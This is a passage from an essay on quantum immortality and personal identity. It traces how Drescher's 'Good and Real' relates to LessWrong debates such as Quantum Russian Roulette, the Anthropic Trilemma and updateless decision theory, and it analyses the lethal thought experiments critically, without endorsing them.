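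The immortalist could avoid the contradiction by looking only one moment ahead, but then the patient should expect to fade, which is what Tegmark expected. Mallah objects that the fading branches do not affect the fully conscious ones, which still exist. He is right, but no one disputed that the fully conscious branches exist.

In a 2001 lecture, David Lewis worried that a person who always survives should expect to become ever more damaged. In Turchin's summary, the philosopher István Aranyosi replies that the relevant branching comes before consciousness is lost, so the person should expect near misses rather than endless injuries. Turchin answers that many chronic conditions cause suffering without removing consciousness. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) treats Lewis's worry as a problem about which later person counts as the same individual. Turchin takes quantum immortality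 more seriously than most of these writers, but he insists that it is an argument against suicide, because if it were true, a person who attempted suicide should expect to survive with serious injury.

### How far Drescher's commitments go

Drescher accepts Everett's many-worlds interpretation, so he must also accept that every outcome occurs. His mechanical view of persons supports treating the survivor as a full successor. It also implies that the dead experience nothing, because a brain that has stopped working can't play back its recordings.

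None of this amounts to the fourth premise. Drescher's account of choice even makes that premise easy to resist, because it lets agents value outcomes they will never experience. An agent who prefers to be alive in both branches can count both and get 55. But an agent who cared only about her own experiences could also predict, evaluate and choose as Drescher describes, and she would get 110. Nothing he is known to have said about choice implies that her preferences are irrational.

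His view that past, present and future are equally real also leaves the question of evidence open. It is compatible with persons being whole histories, as Saunders holds, in which case "I survived" is new information. It is also compatible with there being only momentary stages linked by memory, in which case O'Brien's reply to Papineau holds.

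## How LessWrong discussions of anthropics used the book

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning that grew around the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued about quantum suicide and copied people since 2009. Several of them admired *Good and Real*, but the book seems to have had little direct influence on these arguments. Its influence is easier to trace in discussions of decision theory, in which Drescher himself took part.

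### Readers, critics and Drescher himself

Readers praised the book in a thread of recommendations for newcomers. One, who had just finished it, wondered whether Drescher should sue everyone on the forum "for intellectual plagiarism, or the other way around". Another called it "practically Less Wrong in book form". A third was pleased to find that chapter 2 contained a more elaborate version of a point he had made, but was frustrated that Drescher avoided standard terms such as "isomorphism". These readers mostly recognised ideas they already held, which suggests convergence more than borrowing.

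Yudkowsky called it the reductionist book "for now". But he had talked with Drescher at length and thought Drescher was trying to derive far too much morality from decision theory. Wei Dai was the sharpest critic. He could not make sense of the subjunctive relation that Drescher uses to defend cooperation. Wei Dai devised updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the policy that looks best before she learns which observer she is. He reported that Drescher had come to regard the book's decision theory as inadequate and thought the updateless approach more promising, though possibly not right either. So the forum seems to have influenced Drescher too, at least on decision theory.

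Drescher has an account on LessWrong, where he criticized Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Most of his ten most recent comments are about decision theory, and none concerns quantum suicide or personal identity. Two cite *Good and Real*, both in connection with his version of Newcomb's problem.

In the usual version, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one, which holds $1,000. Drescher made both boxes transparent, so the predictor must predict what the player would do if she saw the million. A player who would take both boxes finds the first one empty and gets $1,000, while a player who would leave the $1,000 gets the million. She therefore does best with a policy of leaving the $1,000, even though taking both would make her $1,000 richer once she can see the million.

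This is very close to updateless reasoning. It also involves a kind of copying, since Drescher describes the predictor as simulating the player, and a player who sees the million might be the simulated one. But the example is about keeping to a policy and doesn't show how a person should value a branch in which she is dead.

### From identical atoms to Russian roulette

Yudkowsky had set out his view of identity before LessWrong existed. His 2008 guide *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity* starts from the fact that amplitudes add only when they belong to the same configuration. Experiments show that "photon 1 here, photon 2 there" and the reverse are a single configuration, so there is no fact about which photon is which. The same goes for atoms, so being the same person can't mean being made of the same atoms. Yudkowsky concludes that a computer model of a frozen brain could preserve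 everything about a person that a night's sleep preserves.

To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky needs both the physics and the premise that only the pattern matters. As one reader objected, somebody could accept the physics and still insist that a person must follow a continuous path through space, which a duplicate on Mars would not have done.

The guide shares many ideas with Drescher's book, including Everett's branches, time without flow and choice as a physical process. It doesn't cite Drescher, however, and at least one of the shared ideas has another known source. A reader later reminded Yudkowsky that he had come across the idea that continuity through time rests on memory in a book by the physicist Julian Barbour.

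The forum's best-known gambling example is Christian Szegedy's *Quantum Russian Roulette* (2009). Sixteen people stake $50,000 each and go to sleep. A quantum event picks one winner, who wakes up with the $800,000 pot, and the other fifteen die without waking. Szegedy argued that since each player wins in some branch, each will experience only going to sleep and waking up $750,000 richer.

If the losers lived, the game would be worth nothing on average:

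(1/16) × $750,000 − (15/16) × $50,000 = $0

The apparent profit comes entirely from leaving out the branches in which a player dies.

Szegedy nonetheless denied believing in quantum immortality. He pointed out that a person could be rescued infinitely many times and still be dead within two hours, if the first rescue gave her an hour and each later one gave her half as long as the one before. He wanted to avoid dying in every branch, and the game didn't make that more likely. His position is therefore closer to the harmlessness claim than to a belief that he would survive every danger.

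Vladimir Nesov, another member, objected that many worlds makes no difference to the calculation, because no term in it represents the thought that everyone survives somewhere. Szegedy replied that a large penalty for certain death would supply that term. This view is consistent, and it would explain why he found the game much more frightening if an unknown digit of pi picked the winner, since the losers would then die in every branch. But the penalty is a preference, and Everett's theory doesn't require anyone to share it.

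*MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a reply to Szegedy, tries to explain why the game is tempting. It represents a person's possible futures as a branching tree and describes a rule that people seem to follow unconsciously. At each fork, exactly one branch is "really me", and the others contain "zombies" whom I will never experience being. If the line of "really me" branches must also never end, it has to run through the branch with the prize, and only zombies die. The reply rejects the rule because a fork can produce two people with nothing to make one of them, rather than the other, the real successor.

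This reply is the LessWrong argument that most resembles Drescher's denial of a self that moves through time, though nothing links it to him. In *MWI, copies and probability*, Roko adds a reason why the rule feels so natural. We remember only the past, and only one path leads from any twig of a tree back to the trunk, so a branching life feels exactly like a single line.

One commenter changed the game so that all the players are frozen before the quantum event and only the winner is revived. No loser is then conscious after the branching, so there are no zombies. Anyone who still objects to the game must care about the lives the losers would have had.

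### The lottery and the trillion copies

Also in September 2009, Yudkowsky asked in *The Anthropic Trilemma* whether copying could change what a person should expect. He imagined someone who exists as a computer program and buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. She sleeps through the draw. If she wins, a computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them for ten seconds, and then merges them into one person. If she loses, she simply wakes up.

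If every copy counts equally, the winning branch has a thousand times as much experience in it as all the losing branches together:

(1/1,000,000,000) × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000

Five seconds after waking, she should therefore expect to have won, with a probability of about 99.9 per cent. After the merger there is one winner again, and her chance of being that winner appears to be one in a billion. Yet anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen. Yudkowsky listed three ways out and raised two further possibilities. *Quantum Immortality*, a later post about a similar puzzle, summarises all five:

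1. People can influence their luck by arranging to have themselves copied.
2. She should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen.
3. Nobody has a personal future, so it is meaningless to expect to wake up tomorrow as oneself and not as Britney Spears.
4. A trillion copies of the same computation contain no more experience than one.
5. Only quantum weight counts, and copying somebody inside a branch doesn't add to it.

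Counting only quantum weight is the natural choice for someone who accepts Everett, and it keeps her chance of winning at one in a billion throughout. But it doesn't settle the argument about quantum suicide, because killing the losers removes conscious weight, and an immortalist can still rescale the weight that remains.

Drescher can reject a self that moves into the future without denying that people have a personal future, because he can distinguish Yudkowsky's successor from Britney Spears's by their memories and by what caused them. Several commenters gave much the same answer without citing him. One suggested that natural selection had determined which causal connections make people care especially about a later person.

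Yudkowsky was not satisfied. He imagined resolving to care only about future selves who win the lottery, and even to reserve his name for them. The next morning he would still look at the losing numbers and wonder what had gone wrong. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* avoids talk of anticipation and asks instead whether someone would give up a chocolate bar now so that one of her copies could have two. Anyone with definite preferences can answer that question, but it is a different question from Yudkowsky's, and answering it doesn't explain why he would almost certainly see the losing numbers.

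The puzzle also predates *Good and Real*. Wei Dai recalled sending a question about probability and copying to the Extropians mailing list in 1997, nine years before the book came out, and said Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom took part in the discussion.

### The updateless dilemma

Earlier that September, Yudkowsky had published a puzzle in which updating on one's own situation leads to a bad bet. An unknown binary digit of pi serves as the coin. On heads, an experimenter puts eighteen copies of a person in green rooms and two in red rooms. On tails, he puts two in green rooms and eighteen in red. He then asks every copy in a green room to approve a deal that gives $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if everyone asked agrees, and each copy cares equally about all the others.

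A copy who wakes in a green room should apparently think heads 90 per cent likely, because nine-tenths of the copies see green after heads and only a tenth do after tails. She works out the value of agreeing as

0.9 × (18 × $1 − 2 × $3) + 0.1 × (2 × $1 − 18 × $3) = $5.60

Before the experiment, the same person would have worked out the value of a policy of agreeing as

0.5 × (18 × $1 − 2 × $3) + 0.5 × (2 × $1 − 18 × $3) = −$20

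She wants her copies to refuse, but each copy that sees green has a reason to accept. An updateless agent keeps to the earlier calculation and refuses.

One commenter proposed making the paradox disappear by using Drescher's Cartesian Camcorder to explain consciousness in simpler terms. This passing suggestion is the clearest case of anyone bringing *Good and Real* into LessWrong's anthropic debates, but it can't work. Another member, Psy-Kosh, showed that the same conflict arises when twenty ordinary people each draw a marble from a bucket containing either eighteen green marbles and two red ones or the reverse. This version involves no copying, and everyone is conscious throughout, so no theory of consciousness could remove the conflict.

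The marble version suggests that the 90 per cent is correct and that the mistake comes in the step from probability to action. All the green-room copies make one decision together, but each calculates as though the whole result depended on her. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take only her share of the responsibility. That means dividing the heads result by eighteen and the tails result by two:

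0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2

The answer is negative again, so she refuses. Yudkowsky admitted that his first reaction to this idea was "Ewwww".

*Outlawing Anthropics*, a later answer to Yudkowsky's post of the same title, recommends imagining a number tattooed on each copy and stating the agent's goals using the numbers instead of "me". The agent then has to decide whose gains she cares about before she can calculate anything. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies updateless reasoning to such cases in general. It relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are linked that are true if the agents hold them. The decisions of Drescher's duplicates are also linked, but because the duplicates run the same process, whatever they believe about each other.

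The quantum suicide experimenter can't use any of this to decide whether to count the branches in which she dies, because that depends on what she values. Wei Dai recognised this when he wrote that his theory turns anthropic problems into ethical ones.

### Preferences about branches

A later follow-up to Szegedy's game makes the ethical question explicit. It treats "Do you believe in quantum immortality?" as the wrong question, because someone can know that she will die in most branches and still not mind. The follow-up calls such a person crazy but doesn't say she is factually mistaken. It doesn't cite Drescher, but his account of choice leads to a similar result, since his agents can care about outcomes they will never experience.

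It also argues that dying gains nothing for a player tempted by the prize, because she would have just as many winning branches if she lost and stayed alive. And if she ignores the branches in which she dies, rare accidents become much more important. Suppose that she wins in one branch in two million, and that one losing result in a million leaves her badly injured instead of dead. There are then about two branches with an injured survivor for every winning branch, so by her own way of counting, she should expect injury with a probability of two-thirds.

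Some people say they refuse to play only because their families would grieve. To test whether this is their real reason, the follow-up describes a lottery in which every losing result instantly destroys the Earth, leaving nobody to mourn. Most people would find that worse, which suggests that they care about the lost lives themselves.

Roko argues in his post that such preferences are hard to keep consistent. In a poll, many members had said they placed little value on extra copies of themselves that they would never interact with. Roko imagines one of them facing a quantum device that either kills him instantly or pays him $100. If he survives, he has lost only a copy in another branch, which he claims not to value, so he ought to be grateful. But if he is grateful afterwards and still refuses another round, his preferences change each time he survives.

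Wei Dai traced the conflict to three beliefs that can't all be true: copies in other branches matter, copies elsewhere in space don't, and both kinds ought to matter equally. Immortalists deny that copies in other branches matter, while Roko accepted that distant copies matter too. A critic replied that the man simply doesn't want to die and would refuse just as firmly if the device used an ordinary coin. Someone might also object to losing half her existing weight across branches even if she wanted no extra copies.

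A thought experiment by Wei Dai makes this last distinction difficult to maintain. A powerful being tells a woman that she lives in a computer simulation and offers to turn it into a paradise. It can also create a billion copies of the unimproved simulation, in which she would live an ordinary life and die. Declining the copies doesn't seem crazy. Then the being admits that it made them a few minutes ago and will shut them down if she declines. Very little has changed, but declining now looks much like quantum suicide.

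His own explanation was that evolution gave people the habit of anticipating experiences, and that the habit will stop being useful once minds can be copied. But much of what people want depends on it, including the wish not to be in pain an hour from now, and he saw no obvious way to translate those wishes into updateless terms. When another member asked him about the problem twelve years later, he said he had mostly given up working on it and knew of no significant progress.
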